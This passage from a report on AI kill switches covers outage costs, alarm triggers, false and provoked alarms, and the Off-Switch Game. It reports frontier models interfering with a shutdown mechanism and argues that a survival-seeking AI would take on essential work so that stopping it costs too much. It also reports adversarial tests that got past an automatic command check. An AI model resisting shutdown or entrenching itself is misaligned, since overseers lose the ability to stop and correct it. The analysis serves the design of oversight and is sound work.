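| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 | $53,000 |
| 8 hours | $1,407 | $195,591 | $6,507 | $10,435 | $83,000 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 | $217,000 |

Much of the loss comes in the first hour. An eight-hour outage costs only 2.3 times as much as a one-hour outage, but a sixteen-hour outage costs 2.6 times as much as an eight-hour one.

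The figures for small businesses look absurdly high because they measure loss per megawatt-hour, and a hairdresser, for example, may lose a moderate sum in an outage but uses very little electricity. Utility Dive reported that the Texas regulator's staff wanted to give this group less weight. The commissioners were comfortable with the higher average, about $35,000, and one of them said, "We have to start somewhere." Only about 3% of the households invited in the competitive parts of the market completed the survey, and they may have cared more about outages than those that didn't.

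### The $2.26 trillion blackout

Stix and colleagues assumed that the blackouts would leave 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States unmet for three months. The European Union buys about 2,697 million megawatt-hours a year and the United States about 3,874 million. Five per cent of their combined sales for a quarter is about 82 million megawatt-hours, or $0.82 trillion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. (The Playbook prints "$0.82 billion" by mistake; its later steps only work with trillions.) Fifteen per cent is about 246 million megawatt-hours, or $3.69 trillion at $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The midpoint is $2.26 trillion.

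The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- The shortage is 5% to 15% and lasts three months. The team chose both figures, and the scenario gives neither.
- Europeans and other Americans value electricity as Texans do.
- A price for outages of 8 to 16 hours also fits three months of repeated blackouts, so a lost megawatt-hour costs as much on the ninetieth day as on the first.
- Outages come without warning on a weekday afternoon, as in Brattle's main results.
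- The low and high cases deserve equal weight.
- Customers' own losses are the whole loss. The scenario also describes public unrest and threats of war, which have no price here.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the price assigned to each megawatt-hour of missing electricity. At Texas prices, the midpoint shortage of 164 million megawatt-hours would cost $5.9 trillion if utilities shared it out as one-hour cuts, but $1.7 trillion at the eight-hour price. European values differ even more. *Variation in the VOLL in Member States*, from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, gives figures for 13 areas, from €7,000 per megawatt-hour in Greece to €69,000 in the Netherlands. Applied to the whole shortage, those two values give losses of €1.1 trillion and €11.3 trillion. Dutch customers can hardly need electricity ten times as badly as Greek ones, so much of the gap probably comes from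 how each country did its study.

Official values can also change sharply. RTO Insider reported that in 2025 federal regulators let MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, raise its figure from $3,500 to $10,000. Britain's has been steadier, with a new survey by the consultancy NERA producing £23,271, almost the same as a 2011 study after inflation. The blackout estimate is good enough to show that such an event would cost trillions, but it is not precise enough for the digits after the decimal point to be meaningful.

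### What to count when something stops

Some of the output that a stop interrupts is lost permanently. For example, a hotel can't sell tonight's empty room tomorrow. But if the guest sleeps at another hotel, that hotel gains most of what the first loses, and society loses only the difference. Company accounts therefore tend to overstate what a stop costs society.

Other output is merely late, and the cost of lateness can grow much faster than the stop itself. Eslamimehr (2026), in *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises*, models what happens when a company suddenly has to stop using a piece of software, for example because of a court order. Suppose customers send the payments firm 100,000 payments an hour and its agents can process 125,000. After a one-hour stop, 100,000 payments are waiting. The agents have to keep up with new payments as well, so they need four hours to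 clear the queue. The total delay is 250,000 payment-hours. After a ten-hour stop, a million payments are waiting, the queue takes 40 hours to clear, and the total delay is 25 million payment-hours. The stop is ten times as long and the delay a hundred times as great. If work arrives at a rate λ, capacity is c, the stop lasts D hours and no customer gives up, the total delay is

½ × λ × D² × (1 + λ / (c − λ)).

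The last term is large when spare capacity is low, so a firm that runs its agents near their limit pays more for every stop.

Costs can also jump at a deadline. Eslamimehr adds penalties that begin after a set number of hours, such as the compensation a bank owes its customers after four. With costs like these, planning for an outage of average length underestimates the expected cost. If a stop is equally likely to last two hours or ten, and the cost rises with the square of its length, the expected cost is 52 units (the average of 4 and 100), but a stop of the average length, six hours, costs only 36. In the paper's three simulated companies, a bank, a mobile network and an airline, the conventional single estimate was too low in 56% to 64% of the simulations. The company data are synthetic, so these percentages are only illustrative.

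Stopping a system can itself do damage, such as when a chemical sits too long in an idle column or a supplier goes bankrupt waiting for payment. Restarting takes staff time even after a short stop, because staff have to find the payments that were interrupted and make sure nobody gets paid twice.

Harm to health needs to be counted separately because it may never appear in a company's accounts. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial and other critical systems, reports that hospitals cancelled 1,134 operations in 13 days after the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests in London. The same survey puts the total cost of that year's attack on Change Healthcare, which handles medical payments in the United States, at about $2.46 billion. That total includes a $22 million ransom and the cost of recovering from the break-in, so it overstates the cost of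 the stop alone.

Lost trust is the hardest item to measure and the easiest to count twice. When a customer leaves, the business loses years of her future fees, some of which may already be counted as income interrupted by the outage. Eslamimehr therefore counts the interrupted income from that customer only until she leaves, and her future fees only from then on.

Many companies simply multiply the length of an outage by a survey figure for the cost of an hour of downtime. Two surveys that Eslamimehr cites show why this is risky. In one, more than 90% of mid-size and large firms put the hourly cost at over $300,000. In the other, 46% of significant outages cost $100,000 or less in total. Both could be true only if the firms differed greatly or many "significant" outages lasted less than 20 minutes.

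### Pricing an internet shutdown

Researchers can rarely inspect the accounts of businesses affected by a government internet shutdown, so they often start from national output. In 2016 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated the cost of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year. Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* explains that his method combines a country's GDP with the length of the shutdown and the population affected. In rough form, if a country produces $200 million a day, a tenth of that depends on the internet, and half the population is offline for five days, the loss is $50 million.

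West estimated that a year of internet shutoffs cost at least $2.4 billion. According to Yoon, in *Government-ordered internet shutoffs cost $2.4 billion last year*, he called this conservative because it left out lost tax revenue and the lost trust of investors, consumers and businesses. Leaving out lost trust does make the estimate conservative, but adding lost tax revenue would count the same loss twice, since people pay taxes out of output that is already in the total.

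A figure based on GDP per day overstates the loss when people can delay a transaction or work around the outage. Someone who can't order shoes on Tuesday may order them on Thursday, and a shopkeeper may take cash. The figure also counts the fifth day the same as the first, although by then people may have found substitutes or run out of money. It leaves out harm that GDP doesn't measure, such as a sick person being unable to call for help. If the researcher counts only the output of the industry that went offline, the figure may also leave out most of the economic harm. For example, a payment company's fees are a tiny fraction of the wages it transfers.

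NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* builds on the Brookings method and on one from CIPESA, an African internet policy group, and offers only "rough estimates". The Internet Society (2025) instead uses a statistical model based on the past economic performance of countries with and without shutdowns. Such a model can capture effects that a daily rate misses, such as lost investment. But governments often cut the internet during protests or coups, which hurt the economy anyway, and the model may attribute some of that harm to the shutdown.

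### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million computers. It is the best-known case of many organisations losing software at once, which makes it a natural starting point for estimating what it would cost to suddenly lose an AI system.

Five days later the insurance and monitoring firm Parametrix published *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), which estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, and industry averages ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. Since $5.4 billion is only about 123 times $44 million, the average presumably covers just the companies that the outage disrupted. Health care lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at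 $1.15 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*.

Other published figures are much higher or lower, mostly because they measure something else. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on the governance of automated systems, cites estimates of up to $10 billion for total losses worldwide. Parametrix expected insurers to pay only $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear the first part of such losses themselves and their policies have low limits. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put insured losses below $1 billion, according to a report that Actuarial Review cites.

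All of these figures are estimates, and Parametrix made its own before most companies could have known their losses. The total also leaves out small firms. Verisk describes an older model of a cloud failure lasting three to six days, in which businesses outside the thousand largest bore 63% of a $15 billion loss.

Dividing $10 billion by 8.5 million computers gives about $1,200 each, but this would be a poor estimate of the cost of stopping an AI agent. Stopping an agent could cost less, because technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, while an operator may be able to restart an agent with one command. It could also cost far more if the agent moves money for thousands of people.

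### Cloud and AI outages since 2025

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, had a major failure in Virginia on 20 October 2025. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million. The firm monitors thousands of online services, so its timings are probably more reliable than its dollar figures. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) describes a severe phase lasting 2 hours 36 minutes and a patchier phase lasting seven and a half hours. At the midpoint of the loss estimate, $575 million, the outage cost about $57 million an hour if both phases count, or about $221 million an hour if nearly all the harm came in the first.

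Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reported within a week that CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated the insured losses worldwide at between $38 million and $581 million. The headline gave the likely figure as about $40 million, so losses near the top of the range were unlikely. A year later, CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reported losses of more than $6 billion in the United States from a Microsoft outage and other recent failures. That total combines several events, so it can't be used to estimate the hourly cost of any one of them.

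The evidence on AI services is mostly about how often they fail. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises a study by Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which reports of problems with an AI service exceeded ten times that service's median. It found six such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may reflect growth in users rather than worse reliability. Ookla took the median over the whole period, so a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily in later months.

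On 3 September 2026 several AI services failed together. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, Claude had problems for almost three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, and Grok and Gemini were also largely unavailable for part of the afternoon. The magazine remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. Most users could probably wait three hours, which suggests that a short stop still did them little harm. Users whose backup was a rival's model were worse off, because the rivals were failing too.

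None of these figures is an audited measurement of what an hour without AI costs. The AWS estimate is the most useful because its timings are precise and it covers a single event, but it is a model of losses at cloud-dependent companies generally. A firm that wants to know the cost of stopping its own agents will learn more by switching some of them off for an hour in a drill and recording what happens.

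### A cost sheet for the payments firm

The engineer can prepare a cost sheet before any alarm. The one below is for the larger firm, which pays the staff of two million businesses, and all the amounts are invented. The firm loses $1 million in fees for every hour the agents are off. The cost of late payments is calculated with the backlog formula, assuming that 100,000 payments arrive every hour, the firm can process 125,000 an hour, and each late payment costs $2.50 a day. The other lines are guesses.

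| Cost, in millions of dollars | One hour | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees lost for good | 1 | 24 | 168 |
| Late payments | under 0.1 | 15 | 735 |
| Damage from stopping, such as bankrupt suppliers | 0 | 2 | 250 |
| Checking and restarting | 7 | 10 | 40 |
| Harm to health, such as medicines people can't buy | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Customers who leave | 2 | 8 | 350 |
| Total | 10 | 60 | 1,583 |
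| Average per hour | 10 | 2.5 | 9.4 |

A one-day stop lasts 24 times as long as a one-hour stop but costs only six times as much, because most of the cost of the shorter stop comes from restarting. A one-week stop lasts seven times as long as a one-day stop but costs 26 times as much, because the queue grows and people run out of savings. The $200 million weekend stop falls between the one-day and one-week stops. The sheet leaves out the harm done when staff learn to bypass the brake.

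If each stop would prevent the same $4 billion of harm, the break-even probability is 0.25% for an hour, 1.5% for a day and about 40% for a week. The one-hour figure assumes that the engineer finds the thief and locks him out before she restarts the agents. The least certain lines in the table are damage from stopping and customers who leave. Halving both would lower the figure for a week to 32%, and doubling both would raise it to 55%. The same changes would put the figure for a day between about 1.4% and 1.8%.

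## Setting the trigger: false, missed and provoked alarms

The engineer at the payments firm knows that a weekend stop is justified if the probability of a real threat is above 5%. Her monitor sounds an alarm but doesn't estimate that probability. To choose a trigger (the evidence or measurement that sets off a stop), she has to work out how likely a real threat is when the alarm sounds. That likelihood depends on the quality of the monitor and on how rare real threats are.

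### Most alarms are false

Suppose one hour in 10,000 holds a real threat. The monitor catches 99% of real threats, and in an hour without one it has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the engineer can expect 0.99 correct alarms and 9,999 × 0.001, or about 10, false ones. The probability that any one alarm is real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%.

About ten alarms in eleven are false, but she should still stop the agents every time, because each alarm has about a 9% chance of being real and stopping is worthwhile above 5%. Eleven stops at $200 million each cost $2.2 billion, and catching the one real threat among them saves almost $4 billion.

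If the monitor's false-alarm rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, she can expect about 100 false alarms over the same period, and the probability becomes

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

Stopping at every alarm would now cost about $20 billion for the same saving. An alarm alone therefore no longer justifies the weekend stop, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise this monitor as 99% accurate.

Odds give the same result more quickly. Before the alarm, the odds of a real threat are 1 to 9,999, and a break-even probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The engineer therefore needs evidence at least 9,999 / 19, or about 526, times as likely under a real threat as without one. An alarm from the better monitor is 990 times as likely (99% divided by 0.1%), and an alarm from the worse one only 99 times. If the better monitor caught every threat instead of 99%, the probability of a real threat after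 an alarm would hardly change, but halving its false-alarm rate would raise that probability from 9% to about 17%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the detected event is. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such software can achieve, and a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, added that the required rate may sometimes be unattainable. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

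The least certain number in these calculations is the one-in-10,000 rate of real threats. If real threats are ten times rarer, even an alarm from the better monitor has only about a 1% chance of being real. The firm can measure its false-alarm rate in a few ordinary months, but it may never see enough real threats to estimate how common they are. This uncertainty matters less when the brake is cheaper. On the firm's cost sheet, an hour's pause breaks even when an alarm has a 0.25% chance of being real, so a 1% chance justifies the pause but not the loss of a weekend.

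### Letting sensors vote

Industrial safety systems reduce false trips by combining several sensors. Suppose three sensors each have a 1% chance of missing a real threat and a 1% chance of tripping when there isn't one, and assume for now that their errors are independent.

With one-of-two voting, either of two channels can stop the process. The system misses a threat only if both channels do, which has a probability of 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But it trips falsely if either channel does, which nearly doubles the false trips, to 1.99%. Two-of-two voting reverses these figures. With two-of-three voting, the system misses a threat if exactly two channels miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

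3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The same sum gives the probability of a false trip. Ye's general rule is that if M of N channels must trip to stop the process, M false trips must happen at once to stop it needlessly.

The first two columns of figures below assume independent channels. The last two assume that 15% of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all the channels at once.

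| Voting | Missed, independent | False trip, independent | Missed, 15% shared | False trip, 15% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.16% | 1.84% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.84% | 0.16% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

A comparison in the refining magazine PTQ (2024) also gives 0.0003 false trips a year for two-of-three voting when a single channel has 0.01. Its figure for missed trips is slightly worse, at 0.04%. Channels can fail unnoticed between inspections, so two failures are most likely to coincide shortly before the next inspection. PTQ notes that two-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error compared with a single channel, but that for each kind another arrangement does better.

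Shared causes account for most of the errors in the table. If each channel has a 1% error rate and 15% of those errors come from a common cause, all three channels fail together 0.15% of the time, which is five times the overall error rate of a system with three independent channels. Calibrating every sensor with the same faulty instrument would be enough to make the channels fail together.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to find out how often failures share a cause. It suggested shared fractions of 11% to 20% for dangerous failures, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups. The review covered failures to act, and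 Ye cautions that the shared fraction for false trips may differ.

If the engineer has three monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm from one of them is about 1% likely to be real. If the monitors are independent, an alarm from two of the three is about 25% likely to be real. That falls to 7% if they share 11% of their errors, and to just over 4% if they share 20%, which is too low to justify the weekend stop.

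Three AI monitors could easily share more than 20% of their errors. If they are copies of one model reading the same records, a customer's new supplier list will probably confuse all of them. If they share half their errors, an alarm from two of the three has about a 2% chance of being real, so the firm gains very little by paying for two extra monitors. A phone call to the customer or a check by the receiving bank is a better second check because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

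### What repeated false alarms do to people

People who respond to alarms also make errors, and their error rate may change with every alarm they hear. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which monitors raised 5,070 alarms. No action was required for 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The researchers also timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms.

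| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Intensive care: time to answer 90% | Ward: modelled response | Ward: time to answer 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

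The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient's monitor keeps sounding may respond more slowly because she or he is busier. Only 27 alarms fell into the highest group in intensive care. On the ward, the observed median response time was lowest in the highest group, at 8.3 minutes, so the slowdown there came from a minority of very late responses.

A follow-up study suggests that nurses were also using judgement. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, researchers filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, required action. Rushing to every alarm would have left nurses little time for other care. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. But response times rose by 15% with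 every hour of the shift, and the researchers suspected that years of needless alarms might affect response times more than those from the most recent two hours.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings are false, and the evidence on whether false alarms weaken later warnings is contradictory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within a month of a warning. Where a county's share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a respondent had taken any protective action were roughly 18% lower. The researchers urged caution, partly because respondents didn't seem to know how often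 their local warnings were false. About 65% rated false alarms as very rare or nonexistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys with 4,162 responses from the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict protective action.

Tornado warnings are a hard test for alarm fatigue because most people hear only a few a year and have a strong reason to heed them. Someone who supervises AI agents may face dozens of requests in a day. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over those months. The agents may have improved, which would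 justify some of the extra trust, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

An experiment by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, avoids that problem because the researchers knew the right answer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

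Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. The results also don't include how often the check blocked harmless commands, which anyone setting a trigger needs to know. Requiring both the tester and the check to object before blocking a command would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%. Allowing either to block alone would have stopped 943, or 90%, hardly more than the check stopped on its own. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, about 5%, so the commands that the check missed were also harder than average for people to catch.

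Many organisations use two-of-two voting, in which a human must confirm an automatic alarm before anything stops. This reduces false trips, but it misses every threat that the human dismisses, and people get worse at judging alarms as they review more of them.

### When somebody wants the stop

A pressure sensor's false alarms come from wear and bad luck, but someone who wants to force a stop can also set off an AI monitor's alarm deliberately. An extortionist or a hostile state might gain from late wages at two million businesses without stealing anything, and each weekend stop they provoked would do $200 million of damage.

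Provoked alarms also make real ones harder to believe. With the better monitor, the engineer expects about 11 alarms in 14 months. If someone provokes one more each month, she will have about 25, and the probability that any given alarm was set off by the threat she fears falls from 9% to 4%. Stopping the agents for the weekend is then no longer worthwhile, so if she follows the formula, she will leave them running when a real thief arrives. Making the monitor less sensitive would have a similar result.

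It is usually better to give attackers little to gain from provoking an alarm. An attacker who can cause only an hour's pause does $10 million of damage instead of $200 million. The firm can also treat each provoked alarm as an intrusion and look for whoever caused it, so the attacker risks being caught. In markets, an approaching trading halt can bring itself on without any attacker, because it tends to speed up the selling that triggers it. This is called the magnet effect.

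A Washington Examiner op-ed against compulsory kill switches, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), takes the worry about harmful stops much further in its title. A switch could cause a catastrophe only if it halted something on which a great many lives depended and someone used it wrongly. That is a good argument against giving one switch such a wide reach, but a weaker one against switches that can stop only a few agents.

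### Too useful to stop

A system can also become hard to stop because people need it. Suppose the engineer fears that the agents will escape and do $4 billion of preventable harm, and that this figure doesn't depend on how many customers the firm has. A weekend stop costs $100 for each business served. With 20,000 customers, the break-even probability is 0.05%. It rises to 5% with two million customers and 50% with 20 million. Beyond 40 million, a weekend stop costs more than it could save even if the escape is certain.

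An AI system that pursued its own survival would have a reason to take on as much essential work as possible, because shutting it down would then do more harm. Successful sales also lead more customers to rely on the system for essential work, so its protection from shutdown can grow even if no person or AI intends it.

Dependence also makes a stop more harmful when people forget how to do the work, and this is harder to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee fast agents may stop forming their own understanding of the task and eventually lose the skills to judge the results. At the payments firm, clerks who once ran payroll by hand may have left or forgotten the procedure. If they have, the firm can't rely on manual payroll as a fallback, and the cost sheet that assumed it could is out of date.

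Managers who depend on the agents also have personal reasons to hesitate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody oversee an agent's output if they benefit from its approval. It also suggests that people regularly do their underlying work without AI to maintain their skills.

### The Off-Switch Game

An AI system that can interfere with its own brake can prevent the trigger from working. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an evaluation by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal after being switched off.

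In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. Their model has two players, a human and a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for the human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but is unsure what U is. It can act without permission, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields zero; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

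A human who never makes mistakes will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore lets the robot keep any gain from acting and avoid any loss. It is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot benefits from the switch because the human's decision carries information about what she wants.

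Suppose a robot proposes a batch of payments that has an 80% chance of being worth $10 million and a 20% chance of losing $30 million. Acting immediately is worth $2 million on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth $8 million, because she blocks every bad batch. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε for good and bad batches alike, waiting is worth 8 − 14ε million dollars, which is better than acting as long as ε is below about 43%.

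| Situation | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance the batch is good, stops are free | $2 million | $8 million | 43% |
| 99% chance the batch is good, stops are free | $9.6 million | $9.9 million | 3% |
| 80% chance the batch is good, each stop costs $20 million | $2 million | $4 million | 8% |

The second row shows why overconfidence is dangerous. A robot that is nearly sure of itself has little to learn from the human, so even a small chance that the human is wrong outweighs the benefit of asking. A completely certain robot will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

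They model human error more realistically, with most mistakes occurring when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises with U, a rough measure of her good sense. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her information. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. Greater uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait, but designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

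The third row of the table adds harm from switching off, which the original game leaves out. If a stop delays wages, a well-meaning robot has to count that harm too, and the human error it should tolerate falls from 43% to 8%. When people depend on an AI system, even a helpful one therefore has less reason to accept a stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) develops a different method of making AI goals compatible with shutdown, but it cites a proposal by Carey and Everitt that addresses this problem. They would require the system to obey a shutdown and the shutdown itself to do no harm.

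### Where the result fails

Researchers have since relaxed most of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Freedman and Gleave showed that the main result holds only if asking the human costs nothing. In the table's second row, waiting gains at most $0.3 million, so the robot should not wait if asking costs more than that.

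A harder problem arises when the robot knows things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant helping someone delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing has a payoff of zero.

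| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is to help her.

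If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is limited, the assistant can defer to her less than it would with no communication, and that giving her more information can also make it defer less. Communication at the payments firm is very limited, because the agent has thousands of pages of records and the engineer has ten minutes to read a summary.

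Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted another gap. If the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) objects that the whole result fails if an agent treats its goal as settled, since human intervention can then only get in its way. It acknowledges the strong reply that rewarding deference in training may reliably produce deference, but this depends on the deference carrying over to situations unlike those in training.

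*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated choices between acting and asking. The AI learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act alone otherwise. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) stays closer to the original idea that the robot learns about the human's preferences from her behaviour, but it allows for her limited rationality.

Researchers also disagree about what an ideal system should do. Early definitions required that it neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button, so that it could not manipulate its operators in either direction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because encouraging its own shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. It also allows the right behaviour to depend on circumstances, which seems sensible for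 a system that might receive a shutdown order halfway through dosing a patient.

Brake designers today can learn more from the game about operators than about AI systems. In the game, a helpful AI has less reason to defer to operators who press the switch carelessly. But existing AI systems may not have the goals the game assumes, so the switch should work whether or not the system cooperates.

### Automatic triggers and human discretion

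An automatic trigger doesn't become less responsive after 50 alarms, and a bonus can't influence it. It also acts quickly, which matters if losses double every 15 minutes. But it responds only to what its designers chose to measure. No one will have written a rule to check whether all seven strange accounts belong to customers of a supplier that merged last week, but the engineer can notice that they do.

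Automatic checks can also fail against a determined opponent. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with deliberately hostile examples, the check missed 12% of attacks before improvements and 7% afterwards. These examples were harsher than normal use, but a firm that fears an intelligent adversary should give them more weight than average results.

Even with the worse monitor, the payments firm can justify an automatic one-hour pause at each alarm. It would pause about 101 times in 14 months. The pauses would cost about $1 billion and would save almost $4 billion if the engineer can find a real thief within the hour. During each pause, she phones customers. Each unrecognised account again quadruples the odds of a real thief, so the first raises the probability from 1% to about 4%, and a second raises it to about 14%. The firm could therefore require two unrecognised accounts before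 a weekend stop.

That schedule still means almost two pauses a week. After a year of them, whoever makes the calls will probably be less thorough, so the firm should keep trying to reduce false alarms even though the sums already favour pausing.

If the firm wrote down months earlier that two unrecognised accounts mean a stop, the engineer doesn't have to argue for one at four o'clock on a Friday, with customers demanding their wages and a manager asking whether she is sure. OpenAI's 2026 rule has a similar effect because it makes a pause the default.

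Committing to stop the agents can also discourage an attacker. A thief who expects the firm to hesitate has a reason to strike just before payday, when a stop is most disruptive. If the thief knows the agents will stop anyway, he gains nothing from that timing. But the same commitment helps an attacker who wants wages to be late, because the firm has promised a stop that will delay them. A firm should therefore commit most strongly to the least disruptive stops, and keep more discretion over those an attacker would want.

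Even a firm commitment needs a way out, since the rule may be wrong. Anthropic's coding agent has a category of actions, such as sending private data outside the company, that its automatic check should never approve. A user who wants one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally, so any exception is deliberate. For other actions, if the check blocks three in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress, the decision returns to the user. This prevents an overactive check from halting all work, but it also hands control to the people who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They may look harder after several blocks, but the published results don't include a test of this.

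The payments firm could let the engineer cancel a weekend stop only if a colleague who has no responsibility for revenue agrees and both record their reasons. Afterwards they can compare those reasons with what happened, and change the trigger before the next alarm instead of during it.

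## Choosing how much to stop and how to restart

On another Friday, the monitor at the payments firm flags a single agent that has sent money to unfamiliar accounts. The engineer can stop that agent, all 300, or something in between. The scope of a stop is how much it halts, which can range from one session to a whole network. A narrow stop does less collateral damage, but it fails if the problem has already spread beyond what was stopped.

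### Finding the source and the switch

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a stop should find out where the incident comes from, who controls the least disruptive measure that would halt it, how to reach them, and how to check that the measure worked. They place possible kill switches at several levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system runs on to the software and networks it acts through. The owner of each level has the technical means to carry out a stop, but may not be the company that built the AI.

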